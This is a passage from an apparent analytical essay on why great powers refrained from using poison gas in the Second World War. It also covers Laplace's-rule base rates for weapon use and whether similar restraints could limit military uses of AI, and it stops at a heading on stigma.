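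Germany also feared nerve gases that the Allies did not have. German chemists had discovered tabun and sarin, which are far deadlier than mustard gas, but in 1943 Otto Ambros, a director of the company that made them, told Hitler that the Allies probably had them too. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, accepts that fear of Allied retaliation significantly influenced at least the German armed forces.

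But cities were also open to reprisal, and that did not stop the bombing. Before the war, British planners feared that Germany would try to knock Britain out with a single massive air attack. Sallagar (1969) notes in *The Road to Total War*, a RAND Corporation study, that this fear did not stop British leaders from doing things that could provoke such an attack. He suggests that months of waiting may have dulled the fear. British leaders also assumed that Hitler, like them, would answer a small raid with a small raid, but he used British raids as an excuse for much larger ones.

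Price and Tannenwald ask why leaders should have feared reprisals with gas more than reprisals with fire bombs or torpedoes. Germany had little to lose from reprisals with torpedoes, because the British surface fleet had cleared much of German merchant shipping from the seas at the start of the war. Hitler worried instead about the United States, as the Kaiser had in 1916.

Bombing is harder to explain by fear of reprisal, because both countries had cities to lose. The fear may not have prevented bombing because a threat works only when the expected punishment is greater than the expected gain, and the Royal Air Force (RAF) expected bombing to win the war. This leaves open why leaders expected so much from bombs and so little from gas.

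The German army became more careful with its gas in the last months of the war, even though fear of reprisal should have faded by then. Allied bombers had wrecked most German cities, and the government had little left to protect. Yet the army gave chemical stocks priority on scarce trains and moved them out of the Allies' path, so that no accident could give the Allies a pretext to retaliate. On 18 April 1945 an accident at a depot in central Germany contaminated the land for twenty kilometres around. The high command wanted to stop moving the stocks and tell the Allies where they were, but Hitler refused. A historian Legro cites suggests that Hitler may have ordered gas attacks at the end and that his officers did not carry them out. If so, the officers may still have feared reprisal when Hitler no longer did, since they could hope to survive the war.

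### The taboo

Historians mostly give three reasons why gas was not used: the warnings each side gave, a general disgust backed by public opinion and the Geneva Protocol, and the armed forces' lack of preparation. Price and Tannenwald argue that the lack of preparation was itself largely a result of the disgust and the law, which between the wars had kept gas from becoming an ordinary weapon that every division carried and trained with. Price (1995), in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, says that in Germany, too, the legal ban was at least part of the reason gas got a low priority when the government allocated resources. On this argument, the taboo had most of its effect before 1939, so it doesn't matter much that generals seldom mentioned morality during the war.

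Submarine warfare and bombing were also in disgrace, so taboo alone can't explain why only gas went unused. One possible explanation, from Scharre and Lamberth, is that total bans outlast more complicated rules. A bomber crew could lawfully attack a factory but not the houses next to it, and at night it could rarely tell which it had hit. A submarine captain could sink a warship but not a liner. The ban on gas applied to every target, so nobody could break it by mistaking one target for another.

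People also disputed the taboo on gas more openly in the 1920s than they do now. When the US Senate debated the Geneva Protocol, Senator David Reed complained that it would force Americans to blow up or bayonet enemies they could have blinded for an hour and then disarmed. Price and Tannenwald point out that even governments that use gas no longer argue this way, and they take this as a sign that the taboo has grown stronger. But some of that strength came from the Second World War. Price describes a 1990 Senate hearing on Iraq at which someone remarked that gas must be terrible because even Hitler had not used it, and nobody in the room knew why he hadn't. The strength of the taboo today is therefore poor evidence of how strong it was in 1939.

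The threat of a German invasion in June 1940 tested the taboo in Britain. General Sir John Dill, the head of the army, proposed spraying mustard gas on German troops as they came ashore. Major General Henderson, one of his senior officers, objected that Britain would be throwing away the principles it was fighting for. Churchill thought Britain did not need to wait for Germany to use gas first, and the RAF prepared aircraft to spray the beaches, but the Germans never invaded. The episode shows that some officers sincerely believed in the taboo, and that the prime minister was willing to override it and risk German retaliation with gas, even though German bombers could easily reach London.

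### Whether gas was worth using

Bret Devereaux, the historian who writes the ACOUP blog, thinks both explanations wrongly assume that gas was a good weapon. Besides his point about cheap masks, he argues that gas suits the best modern armies badly. He draws on the political scientist Stephen Biddle's account of how such armies learned to survive modern firepower after 1914. They hide, spread out, and go round strong positions instead of attacking them head on, and they let junior officers decide how. Their attacks succeed if they move faster than the defenders can react.

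An army that fights like this gains little from gas. Mustard gas lingers, so it also hinders the side that used it when that side attacks or counterattacks. Nerve gases clear faster but are expensive and difficult to store. Devereaux doubts that any government in such a war would have left a war-winning weapon unused. He says something other than conscience kept Stalin from using gas when the Germans were close to Moscow.

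The German record supports Legro's argument. In 1939 the German army planned to break through with tanks and motorised infantry, cut the enemy's supply lines and surround its forces. Gas shells and equipment would have clogged the roads, and men injured by gas needed extensive care. Gas attacks also required control from the top, whereas the German system left local decisions to local commanders. Legro adds practical reasons in his 2000 chapter: many of the newest agents were not ready to fire or drop when the war began, raw materials were short, and Germany was winning without them.

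Many soldiers thought gas would be useful. A British review in 1939 predicted that chemical troops would do more in the next war than they had in the last. After trials that December, British officers called gas a potential weapon of great value. General Hermann Ochsner, who headed Germany's chemical troops, argued that the side that attacked first would gain even if both were equally prepared, because it could choose the time and place. In July 1944, British planners thought gas might help the Allies break through if their advance stalled in France or Italy. Omar Bradley, who commanded the American troops on D-Day, wrote afterwards that even a light sprinkling of gas on Omaha Beach could have made them lose their foothold.

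Bradley's example is the most damaging to Devereaux's argument, because troops crowded on a beach can't go around a gassed area. But the argument still holds if gas was sometimes useful, as long as a ton of it usually did less than a ton of explosives. This was probably true for an army that had plenty of shells and faced enemies with good gas masks.

Britain's bombing of Germany is a harder problem for his view. If armies simply used what worked, Britain should have stopped bombing at night in 1941. A British study of aerial photographs that August found that only about a third of the crews who claimed to have attacked their target had dropped their bombs within five miles of it. The RAF responded by building more bombers. The services' beliefs about a weapon mattered more than its performance, and they had formed their beliefs about bombs and gas long before they had the evidence.

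### Organisational culture

Legro attributes these beliefs to organisational culture, meaning each armed service's settled views about the right way to fight. A service promotes officers who share these views, funds weapons that suit them, and tends to discount reports that contradict them. In a crisis, a political leader can choose only among options the services have prepared, and hears about those options mostly from the services. Legro therefore expects a country to escalate using the kinds of warfare its services favour and to hold back from those they dislike, even if both look equally useful to an outsider.

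In Germany, the submarine service attracted some of the navy's most ambitious officers, and its commander, Karl Dönitz, made attacking merchant ships its main task again. The British navy saw submarines as a weapon for weaker countries, and trained its crews mainly to gather intelligence and to attack warships when they got the chance. It never seriously considered using submarines to blockade Japan, its main expected enemy for most of the period, even though Japan depended on sea trade and Britain could not afford enough battleships for the Pacific.

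In the air the positions were reversed. Hugh Trenchard, who led the RAF for most of the 1920s, taught that the effect of bombing on morale was twenty times as important as the physical damage. He promoted officers who agreed and founded colleges that taught the same doctrine. The Luftwaffe thought more like an army. Its first priority was destroying the enemy's air force, its second was helping the army and navy, and its last was attacking the enemy's homeland. It required its heavy bombers to be able to dive, which made them worse at long-range bombing.

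No important service in either country wanted gas. British army officers remembered it from the First World War as a nuisance that had brought in civilian chemists and privileged special companies. The artillery was responsible for gas, but according to Legro its officers cared more about their horses than about technical equipment. The RAF might have been more willing to use gas, but not if it meant carrying fewer ordinary bombs. In 1942 Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding drafted an article proposing that Britain drop mustard gas on Germany, and the chiefs of staff made him remove the proposal.

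Churchill's experience in 1944 is some of the best evidence for this theory. In July, with German flying bombs falling on London, he asked the chiefs of staff for a cold-blooded study of using gas on Germany. They advised against it, partly because they trusted explosives and fire bombs and did not want to replace them. Churchill was unconvinced but gave way, complaining that he could not fight the parsons and the warriors at the same time. His remark is some evidence that the taboo mattered too.

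### How governments responded to accidents

Legro tests the theory on accidents and other incidents that neither government wanted. When leaders on both sides are trying to keep a limit, an accident shows which military services will use it as an excuse to break that limit.

| Incident | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| *Athenia*, September 1939 | A German submarine sank a British passenger liner | Britain called it deliberate, and the limits soon collapsed |
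| Jasło bridge, September 1939 | Polish troops used mustard gas on German soldiers | Germany assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it |
| Mönchengladbach, May 1940 | British bombers attacked a German town, possibly without authority | Germany did nothing |
| London, August 1940 | German bombers missed their targets and hit the capital | Britain bombed Berlin |
| Eastern Front, summer 1941 | German units sent in five reports of Soviet gas, and twelve men had mustard-gas wounds | Germany decided that the evidence was too weak |
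| Bari, December 1943 | German bombs hit an American ship loaded with mustard gas | The Allies censored the news |
| Anzio, Italy | A German shell hit an Allied gas store, and gas drifted towards the German lines | The Allied commander explained, and the Germans believed him |

On the evening of 3 September, the German submarine U-30, under a young captain named Fritz-Julius Lemp, torpedoed the *Athenia* from within 800 yards, about 250 miles north-west of Ireland. The sinking killed 112 of the 1,200 people on board. Lemp said he had taken the ship for an armed cruiser because it was zigzagging without lights. Legro says that neither claim was true and that on a clear evening Lemp should have seen lifeboats and no guns, though according to other accounts the ship was blacked out. When the news reached Berlin, Hitler and the head of the navy refused to believe that a German submarine was responsible.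 Dönitz, who had trained the captains, thought it quite likely. He had taught them never to miss a chance, and they received instructions on the prize rules only on the eve of war.

British submarine crews made different mistakes. The first vessel they sank, a week after the sinking of the *Athenia*, was another British submarine, the sort of target they had trained to attack. In December, HMS *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* and could easily have torpedoed it. The submarine's captain instead surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, as the law required, but a German aircraft drove him off. The *Bremen* was carrying troops, so he could lawfully have sunk it.

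On the night of 24 August 1940, twelve German bombers overshot an aircraft factory and an oil refinery east of London and accidentally bombed the city, killing four people. Hitler was furious and sent the crews to the infantry, a far harsher punishment than Lemp received. Churchill sent about a hundred bombers to Berlin the next night. He may have known that the London bombing was a mistake, and he had asked in July about being ready to bomb Berlin by 1 September.

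Legro attributes Churchill's change of mind about unrestricted bombing to the influence of the RAF. Churchill had doubted since the First World War that bombing civilians could win wars, and on 7 May 1940 he opposed unrestricted bombing. By 8 July he could see no way to defeat Hitler except a devastating attack by heavy bombers. In between, he had become prime minister and heard a great deal from the air force. But the fall of France could also explain the change, because it left Britain with almost no other way to hit Germany. Legro's best answer to this objection is that Britain had bombers rather than some other means of attack because of what the RAF had believed for twenty years.

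Sallagar explains the end of the limits on bombing differently. He thinks Britain drifted into attacking cities because its crews could not find smaller targets at night and each change in their orders looked minor, whereas Hitler chose to attack London. Hitler had threatened to invade Britain but doubted that he could, and a spectacular attack on London offered a way out of the embarrassment. In Sallagar's view, the accident and the raids on Berlin were an excuse, and Hitler would have attacked London anyway. Legro and Sallagar differ over causes, but both imply that an accident matters much less than what leaders already want to do.

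Commanders were not looking for an excuse to use gas. When mustard gas killed and injured several Germans at the Jasło bridge in southern Poland, the German foreign ministry wanted to use the attack for propaganda. General Franz Halder, the chief of the army staff, stopped the ministry, apparently because he feared starting a gas war. In late 1940, when British commanders heard that Italy might use gas in Ethiopia, the War Office decided that nobody should publicise any such attack. In 1942 the British army preferred to ignore strong evidence that Japan was using gas in China.

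The worst of these incidents was at Bari, a port in southern Italy. German bombers hit the American ship *John Harvey*, which was carrying 2,000 mustard-gas bombs in case Germany used gas first. The gas spread through the harbour and the town. Soldiers and about 1,000 civilians died, many from the poisoned water and air. Allied censors let doctors describe the injuries only in general terms. When the secret began to leak, the Allied chiefs prepared a statement repeating that they would not use gas first.

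Legro contrasts this silence with Churchill's response to four deaths in London. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the gas at Bari belonged to the Allies. They had no German gas attack to avenge, the incident was deeply embarrassing, and publicity might have given Germany a pretext to use gas. Jasło is a better comparison because the Poles had used gas against German troops, but Germany was about to defeat Poland and had no need to retaliate.

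Fear of reprisal also explains most of the silence about gas. Halder feared it, and so did the War Office in 1940, which thought that complaining without retaliating would show Germany that Britain was afraid of a gas war. In 1942 the army worried that Japan might use gas in India. The evidence from 1944 favours Legro more clearly, because the British chiefs still would not accept that Japan had used gas, even though India was by then no longer in danger.

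By Legro's scoring, his theory correctly predicts the outcome in all seven cases he compares, and the best rival theory does so in three. He chose the cases and decided what each theory predicted, so the score is weaker evidence than it seems. Other cases fit less well. The American navy had a culture that favoured battleships about as strongly as the British navy's did, but it turned to unrestricted submarine warfare on its first day at war. Legro could answer that his article is about accidents, whereas this was a deliberate decision. In that case, culture may determine what armed forces do when their leaders are undecided, but have much less effect once the leaders have decided. The British army is another exception, because it disliked gas but proposed using it on the invasion beaches when it saw a real need.

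### Gas against enemies that could not reply

If fear of reprisal was the main restraint, countries should have used gas on enemies that could not retaliate with it, as Italy did in Ethiopia. Italy invaded in October 1935, and within three months its aircraft were dropping and spraying mustard gas on soldiers and civilians who had no masks. Both Italy and Ethiopia had joined the Geneva Protocol. Five years later Italy fought Britain, also in Ethiopia. Britain could retaliate with gas, and there is no good evidence that Italy used it on British troops.

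Price and Tannenwald accept that Italy broke the taboo but think that how it did so shows what the taboo covered. The Italian government said that Ethiopia had shown itself unworthy of the rank of a civilised nation. The 1899 declaration had similarly protected only the countries that were party to it, which were mostly European. Unlike Germany in 1915, Italy did not defend gas as humane. The taboo may therefore have been real but limited to wars between countries that regarded each other as equals. This is plausible, but such a taboo is very hard to tell apart from fear of reprisal, because the countries that Europeans regarded as equals were mostly the ones with chemical industries.

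Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia partly supports Devereaux's argument, since gas worked well against people without masks. But he also argues that a modern army doesn't need gas against a weaker one, because its ordinary weapons are enough. Italy used it anyway, so either its army was less modern than it looked, or armies sometimes use gas because it is convenient.

Japan used gas much as it used germ weapons. It used irritants and then mustard gas against Chinese troops, who had few masks and no gas of their own, but it made no large gas attack on American or British forces. In June 1942 Roosevelt publicly warned that the United States would retaliate if Japan went on using gas in China. British policy that year was to keep quiet, but Roosevelt's warning didn't start a gas war, so the War Office's reasons for silence may have been weaker than it thought.

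The United States is the hardest case to explain by fear of reprisal. In 1944 and 1945 Japanese soldiers fought from caves and tunnels on one Pacific island after another. Price and Tannenwald say that gas would have been enormously effective there and that Japan posed no threat of retaliation. American troops instead burned the defenders alive with flamethrowers, which Legro notes the Allies found acceptable. Devereaux's argument doesn't fit this case well either, because men dug into caves were fighting the slow, fixed kind of battle in which he thinks gas can still be useful, even if the Americans could win without it.

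Using gas against Japan would have carried some risk. Japan could have used more gas on the Chinese, and until Germany surrendered in May 1945, a gas war in the Pacific might have spread to Europe. But by the last summer of the war neither danger was large. The most important restraint was probably Roosevelt, who firmly opposed gas and died in April 1945. Price adds that by that summer, racist American propaganda about the Japanese had made gas more acceptable to much of the public.

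On 29 May 1945 General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, proposed using gas on the last pockets of Japanese resistance. Thousands of Americans were dying in the battle for Okinawa, and the invasion of Japan was still to come. Marshall said that gas was no less humane than phosphorus or flamethrowers, and that the army did not have to use it on civilians. The United States had not acted on the proposal when Japan surrendered in August.

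*Unthinkable and Tragic* (Dolan, 2013) uses Marshall's proposal to argue that a taboo weakens when it conflicts with another duty. Psychologists have found that people refuse to trade something sacred for money or convenience, but will agonise over trading it for something else they hold sacred. Marshall's competing duty was presumably to his own soldiers. If Dolan is right, leaders can resist many temptations to break a taboo in a small war and still break it in a large one, when doing so can save thousands of their own troops. The Franck Report, written two weeks after Marshall's proposal, assumed that the American public would still have disapproved of gas, but the proposal never got far enough to test that assumption.

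### What survives

Britain and Germany refrained from using gas against each other mainly because each could retaliate with it and neither expected much from it. Both conditions seem to have been necessary. Italy and Japan used gas against enemies that could not retaliate with it. Britain prepared to use gas first against a landing on its beaches, where it would have been valuable, even though Germany could retaliate. The danger of retaliation was just as plain with bombing, but the RAF believed bombing could win the war and the cabinet had few other ways to fight. Fear of retaliation can therefore keep the services from using a weapon they regard as marginal, but it is much less reliable when an influential service has built its plans around the weapon.

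Devereaux's and Legro's explanations partly overlap, since the German army's dislike of gas came from a sensible judgement about moving quickly. Where they disagree, Legro's is more convincing. The RAF still believed in night bombing when photographs showed it was failing, and the British chiefs rejected gas in 1944 although their own planners saw uses for it. Legro's theory is weakest where a government badly needed a method that its services had neglected, as the American navy needed submarines after Pearl Harbor.

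The taboo probably mattered most in peacetime, by discouraging armies from including gas in their ordinary plans, though this effect is hard to separate from officers' existing dislike of gas. The best evidence that the taboo mattered in wartime comes from the Pacific, where by 1945 the United States had gas, good targets and little reason to fear retaliation. Even there, the taboo depended heavily on Roosevelt, since Marshall proposed using gas less than seven weeks after Roosevelt died.

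## How much can a count of past weapons tell us?

Gas, submarines and bombers are only three cases from one war. Someone forecasting whether a great power would use a military form of AI would usually start with a base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which an outcome occurred. Here that means listing the weapons great powers had in major wars and counting how many they used.

### A worked example

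The table below is the author's own count, meant only to show how such an estimate works. It lists fourteen pairings of a weapon with a world war. A weapon counts as used on a large scale if a great power made it a regular part of its operations against another great power, or used it to kill at least a thousand of the other power's people. A question mark means that a reasonable person could code the case the other way.

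| Weapon and war | Who had it | Forbidden? | Could the enemy reply in kind? | Used on a large scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas, 1914–18 | Both sides | Yes | Yes, within months | Yes |
| Submarine attacks without warning, 1914–18 | Both sides | Yes | Barely | Yes |
| Bombing of towns, 1914–18 | Both sides | Yes? | Yes | Yes? |
| Tanks, 1914–18 | Both sides? | No | Barely | Yes |
| Germ weapons, 1914–18 | Germany | No? | Unclear | No |
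| Poison gas, 1939–45 | Both sides | Yes | Yes | No? |
| Nerve agents, 1939–45 | Germany | Yes | Only with older gases | No |
| Germ weapons, 1939–45 | Mainly Japan | Yes | Unclear | No? |
| Submarine attacks without warning, 1939–45 | Both sides | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Bombing of cities, 1939–45 | Both sides | Yes? | Yes | Yes |
| Tanks, 1939–45 | Both sides | No | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft carriers, 1939–45 | Both sides | No | Yes | Yes |
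| Ballistic missiles, 1944–45 | Germany | No | No | Yes? |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | United States | No | No | Yes |

Some doubts are about law. A Hague rule of 1907 protected undefended towns, but no treaty in force dealt specifically with bombers, and the old rule against poison may or may not have covered germs. Other doubts are about scale. Air raids killed about 1,400 people in Britain in all of the First World War, and Germany built only a handful of tanks. Japan used gas and germs on a large scale, but against China, which was not a great power.

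### Nerve agents and ballistic missiles

The German chemist Gerhard Schrader and his team made tabun, the first military nerve agent, in 1936 while looking for insecticides, and sarin two years later. During the war Germany produced at least 12,000 tons of tabun but only 60 tons of sarin, according to *Simple Chemical and Cholinesterase Methods for the Detection of Nerve Agents*. The Allies had no nerve agents but plenty of older gases. *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons* (Pitschmann, 2014) puts the great powers' combined stocks at more than 400,000 tons, two-thirds of it blistering agents such as mustard gas.

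At his trial after the war, Otto Ambros described the meeting of 15 May 1943 at which he told Hitler that the Allies probably had nerve agents too. According to the transcript in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VII*, Ambros first reported that for most gases Germany had not met even half of the general staff's requirements. Hitler asked what the other side was doing, and said that Germany had a monopoly in tabun, at least. Ambros replied that chemists had published on tabun as early as 1902 and that both nerve agents appeared in patents. On the next page, hosted on the website PHDN, he says he warned that other countries could soon make far more of these gases than Germany. He also says that the question came up again in August 1944, and names Joseph Goebbels and Martin Bormann among those who wanted gas warfare.

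Ambros was a defendant and had a strong motive to present himself as the man who prevented a nerve-gas war. If he was telling the truth, though, the table's column on reprisal should have two entries, "no" for the facts and "yes" for what Hitler heard. Iraq was the first to use a nerve agent on a battlefield, when it attacked Iranian troops with tabun in February 1984. The attack killed more than 300 people within half an hour, according to *Advances in toxicology and medical treatment of chemical warfare nerve agents*.

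The V-2, the first ballistic missile used in war, is a much clearer case of use, but its usefulness is doubtful. Germany built nearly 6,000 V-2s and launched the first in combat on 8 September 1944. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *V-2 with Meillerwagen*, 1,115 of them hit England, where they killed 2,754 people, and 1,524 hit continental Europe. Nobody could shoot one down, and because it flew faster than sound, it arrived without warning. But Germany's flying bombs and rockets missed their aim points by more than nine miles on average, and the V-2 took more than 10,000 people and 3,000 vehicles to operate.

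The historian Michael Neufeld, interviewed in the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program*, estimates that V-2s killed about 5,000 people. At least 10,000 prisoners died as a result of producing them. He calls the missile an extraordinarily expensive way to drop a one-ton bomb on a city, and thinks Germany would have done better to spend the money on aircraft. In his view, the V-2 came too early to be effective, because ballistic missiles became a global threat only with nuclear warheads and much better guidance.

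### The base rate under three rules

Great powers used ten of the fourteen weapons (71%) on a large scale. They used five of the eight forbidden ones (63%) and eight of the nine that both sides had (89%).

Raw shares are misleading when there are so few cases. If the great powers had used all nine of the weapons that both sides had, the raw share would be 100%, but nine cases can't justify certainty about a tenth. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a correction in the eighteenth century, now called the rule of succession. If something has happened in k of n trials, the estimated chance that it will happen in the next one is

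(k + 1) / (n + 2).

The formula assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance of success and that, before the first trial, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. It gives the average of those values, weighted by how likely each one is given the results. This equals the share of successes in the record after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

| Which weapons count | Used | Laplace's rule | Range with doubtful codings changed |
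|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 of 14 | 11/16 = 69% | 56% to 81% |
| Only forbidden ones | 5 of 8 | 6/10 = 60% | 44% to 80% |
| Only those both sides had | 8 of 9 | 9/11 = 82% | 70% to 91% |

The high figures come from counting Japan's attacks on China as large-scale use. The low figure for all weapons comes from treating the V-2 and the air raids of 1914–18 as too small to count as large-scale use. The low figure for forbidden weapons comes from leaving out bombing, on the grounds that no treaty specifically covered it, and adding the germ weapons of 1914–18. The low figure for weapons both sides had comes from leaving out the tanks of 1914–18 and again treating that war's air raids as too small.

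Estimates from the same two wars therefore range from 44% to 91%. Even if every coding were certain, eight forbidden weapons would be a very small sample. On Laplace's assumptions, there is a 90% chance that the underlying rate for forbidden weapons is between about 35% and 83%. A sample this small can rule out the claims that armies always use forbidden weapons and that they hardly ever do, but few people claim either.

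In the table, armies used eight of the nine weapons that both sides had but only two of the five that one side had. If fear of reprisal restrains armies, they should be more willing to use weapons that only they have. The most likely explanation for this result is that states copy weapons they think are useful, so when both sides have a weapon, both usually think it is worth using. The count can't separate this effect from the effect of reprisal, so it can't show how much fear of reprisal restrains armies, even though that fear best explains why Britain and Germany did not use gas on each other in the Second World War.

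### What is wrong with the count

Laplace's rule assumes independent trials, but the fourteen pairs in the table are not independent, and in some ways they amount to only two cases. Nine of them come from the Second World War, in which the same few leaders made most of the decisions. The First World War also influenced the Second, because officers who disliked gas in 1939 remembered it from 1918.

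Gas shows how badly a count of past uses can mislead. In 1939, gas had been used on a large scale in one major war out of one, so Laplace's rule would have put the chance of large-scale use in the next at 2/3. *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages* notes that many people did expect gas to be decisive again, and they were wrong. The rule also gives 2/3 for unrestricted submarine warfare, which did happen again. The outcomes differed because of what leaders and their services thought of the two weapons, which the formula doesn't include.

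The list also leaves out weapons that states abandoned before they could use them in a major war. CNAS notes that the United States and the Soviet Union both held back from anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs without any formal agreement. Most abandoned weapons are less well known. But it also leaves out lorries, field telephones and many other things that every army used and nobody argued about. There is no obvious limit to how many of either kind to add. Adding ten abandoned weapons would lower the Laplace estimate for all weapons from 69% to 42%, and adding ten ordinary technologies would raise it to 81%.

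A "yes" for use also covers very different amounts of use. The V-2 and the bombing of cities in the Second World War both count as a "yes", although American bombers killed perhaps twenty times as many people in one night over Tokyo as all the V-2s did in seven months. A general who needs to know whether AI will matter in a war learns little from a count that weights them equally.

The most serious gap is that no major war has taken place between states that could destroy each other. With no such wars to count, Laplace's rule gives its starting value of 1/2. If each year since Nagasaki counts as a trial, the same rule gives about a 1% chance that someone will use a nuclear weapon next year. We can't learn much from either number about a war between the United States and China, since the first uses no evidence and the second comes almost entirely from years of peace between nuclear powers.

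Forecasters of AI have run into the same problem. Tom Davidson, working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered using Laplace's rule to estimate when AI would match human abilities but found it severely flawed. *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, an online discussion of his work, explains that the early estimates depend heavily on whether a trial is a day, a year or thirty years. Davidson instead chose the starting probability using common sense and comparable cases. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* also warns that the rule does particularly badly when the record is short and other knowledge suggests a long wait. For weapons, a forecaster would have to start by judging how useful the weapon looks and who could retaliate, and the count adds little to that judgement.

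### Two wider lists

Restraint looks like the exception in the fourteen pairs above, but a longer list makes it look normal. CNAS's review of arms control includes a table of 44 attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Hindu laws on poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. The outcome is unknown for three of them. On a rough tally, 29 of the other 41 have held at least partly, and twelve failed, lapsed or later collapsed. Those 29 are 71% of the limits with known outcomes, the same as the share of weapons that great powers used in the fourteen pairs.

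They differ mainly in what they include. Many of the limits that CNAS lists apply in peacetime, or to places such as Antarctica and the moon where nobody was fighting. Nine entries are rules or understandings that the world wars tested directly. Six mostly held, but four of those covered exploding bullets, expanding bullets, saw-backed bayonets and poison, which armies could easily do without. The three that failed covered gas in the First World War, submarines, and the bombing of undefended towns.

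Two older cases on the list suggest why a peacetime record may not carry over to war. Japan largely stopped making guns in the early seventeenth century and did without them for about 250 years. CNAS thinks the decisive reason was that Japan had weak neighbours and almost no enemies at home, though samurai culture also prized the sword. Henry VIII of England restricted guns to the rich in 1523, but when he went to war with France twenty years later, he allowed every male aged 16 or over to have them.

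AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked mostly at civilian technology. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but left it alone because of harms that would fall on others. It has investigated three so far:

- geoengineering, meaning deliberate cooling of the planet, which might be worth trillions of dollars a year and cost about a thousandth of that;
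- nuclear power, which Italy banned and American safety rules made about ten times as expensive to build;
- human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine, and which might have brought covid vaccines more than a month sooner.

*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) concludes that social norms can hold back even a very valuable technology, especially when regulators enforce them. It also finds that a technology improves more slowly when people don't deploy it. Until about 1970, American and French nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them, but regulation and public opposition then reversed the trend. If this applies to weapons, an army that avoided some use of AI in peacetime would start a war with a worse version of it, and might then see less reason to use it. Price and Tannenwald give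 a similar explanation for why armies were unprepared for gas in 1939.

These cases can't supply a base rate, because AI Impacts looked for technologies that people had resisted and did not count the ones they had adopted. Korzekwa's main doubt is that it is often unclear who was tempted to pursue the technology. Most of the benefit of faster vaccines, for example, would have gone to the public rather than to the companies that made them. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* mentions weapons only in lists of plausible cases that AI Impacts has not investigated. The project's definition would also exclude restraint that came from fear of reprisal, since reprisal is a harm to oneself. Drug companies did not risk being conquered if they obeyed an ethics board, so the cases are better evidence about what states might decline to build in peacetime than about what they would do in a major war.

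### Choosing the comparison

Which past technology we compare AI to can change the estimate more than any of the codings. Gas was used on a large scale in one of the two world wars, so Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/2 that it would be used that way in the next one. Radio was used in both, which gives 3/4. That is plainly too low, because no great power today would fight without radio, and it again shows that the formula is unreliable with only two cases.

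If AI is like radio or electricity, a great power would almost certainly use it in a major war, and the open questions are how much and how well. The US Navy's first fifteen years with radio would then be a better guide than the Geneva Protocol. CNAS favours this comparison for AI as a whole. It argues that "no AI" could never be as clear a rule as "no gas", and would be more like a late nineteenth-century agreement to fight without industrial technology.

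But gas was a product of a general-purpose technology, industrial chemistry. In the Second World War every great power used chemistry as fully as it could, for explosives, fuel and medicines, yet none used gas on a large scale against another great power. CNAS makes a similar point about the internal combustion engine, which made both submarines and aircraft possible. Governments tried to limit what submarines and aircraft could attack, but didn't try to limit engines. Armies could likewise use AI everywhere and still hold back from one use of it, so a forecast has to specify which use of AI it covers.

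AI for logistics and image analysis looks most like electricity. Decision-support systems resemble radio, which also gave distant commanders more control. AI in cyber operations is closer to codebreaking, which states do in secret and have never seriously tried to ban.

Autonomous weapons are the hardest to match with a past weapon. Submarines under the prize rules are a better comparison than gas or blinding lasers, which people who want to ban autonomous weapons tend to cite. Gas and blinding lasers are separate weapons that an army can leave out of its arsenal, but an autonomous drone may differ from an ordinary one only in its software. The rule that governments discuss most is that a person should approve each attack, which would limit how the weapon is used, as the prize rules did for submarines. Great powers broke the prize rules in both world wars, but two cases are too few to estimate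 how often such rules fail.

The table has no good comparison for AI in nuclear command. Even the atomic bomb is a poor match, because the United States used it against an enemy that had none, while a state that let software influence a nuclear launch would face an enemy that could destroy it.

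## Would the same restraints work on AI?

Britain and Germany refrained from using gas on each other in the Second World War mainly because each could retaliate with it and neither expected it to help much. Great powers do expect a great deal from AI, so fear of reprisal, stigma or an agreed limit would have to hold back a technology that many generals want, as fear of American intervention held back German submarines for a while in the First World War. Companies might add a further restraint by refusing to supply armed forces.

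### Fear of reprisal

The threat of reprisal in kind deters a state only if it would be worse off with both sides using the weapon than with neither using it. A simple calculation shows when first use pays. Suppose a state gains g for each month in which it alone uses a weapon, and loses d for each month in which both sides use it, compared with neither doing so. The enemy needs t months to reply, and the war will last T months. First use pays if

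g × t > d × (T − t).

If g is 3, d is 1 and the war will last 24 months, using the weapon first is worthwhile only if the enemy needs more than six months to respond. These numbers are invented, but Germany's actual lead with chlorine gas in 1915 lasted five months, from Ypres to Loos.

Retaliation for the first use of autonomous weapons could be either very fast or very slow. An army whose drones already have an autonomous mode could switch it on within minutes, which ought to deter an enemy from using such weapons first. But the army would have to notice that the enemy had done so. Soldiers under attack by drones can't easily tell whether a person approved each strike, so a state might use autonomous weapons for months without provoking retaliation. A state that hadn't used them might also face retaliation if its enemy assumed it had.

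For many uses of AI, d is negative. If two opposing fleets both let software shoot down incoming missiles, each is harder to sink than if neither did, so neither has any reason to hold back. The same goes for automating supply and maintenance. Fear of reprisal is more likely to restrain uses that would hurt both sides, such as large swarms of drones that hunt soldiers, or software that could escalate a battle before anyone stopped it.

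Even there, fear of an enemy's AI may lead a state to use its own sooner rather than hold back. Gas could not disarm an enemy in the first hour of a war. If AI let one side wreck the other's missiles or networks before people could react, the victim might be unable to retaliate, so each side would have a reason to switch its own software on early. No one knows whether AI will give such an advantage to whoever strikes first, but a government that merely suspected it would feel the same pressure.

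The threat of reprisal probably protects targets better than it restricts methods, because a victim can see what the enemy hit but not how the enemy chose it. A state might spare its enemy's power stations from cyberattack for fear of losing its own, and still use AI to plan every attack it did make. But even without a threat of reprisal, a state has a strong reason not to let software decide on a nuclear launch, because its survival would depend on that software's reliability.

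### Stigma

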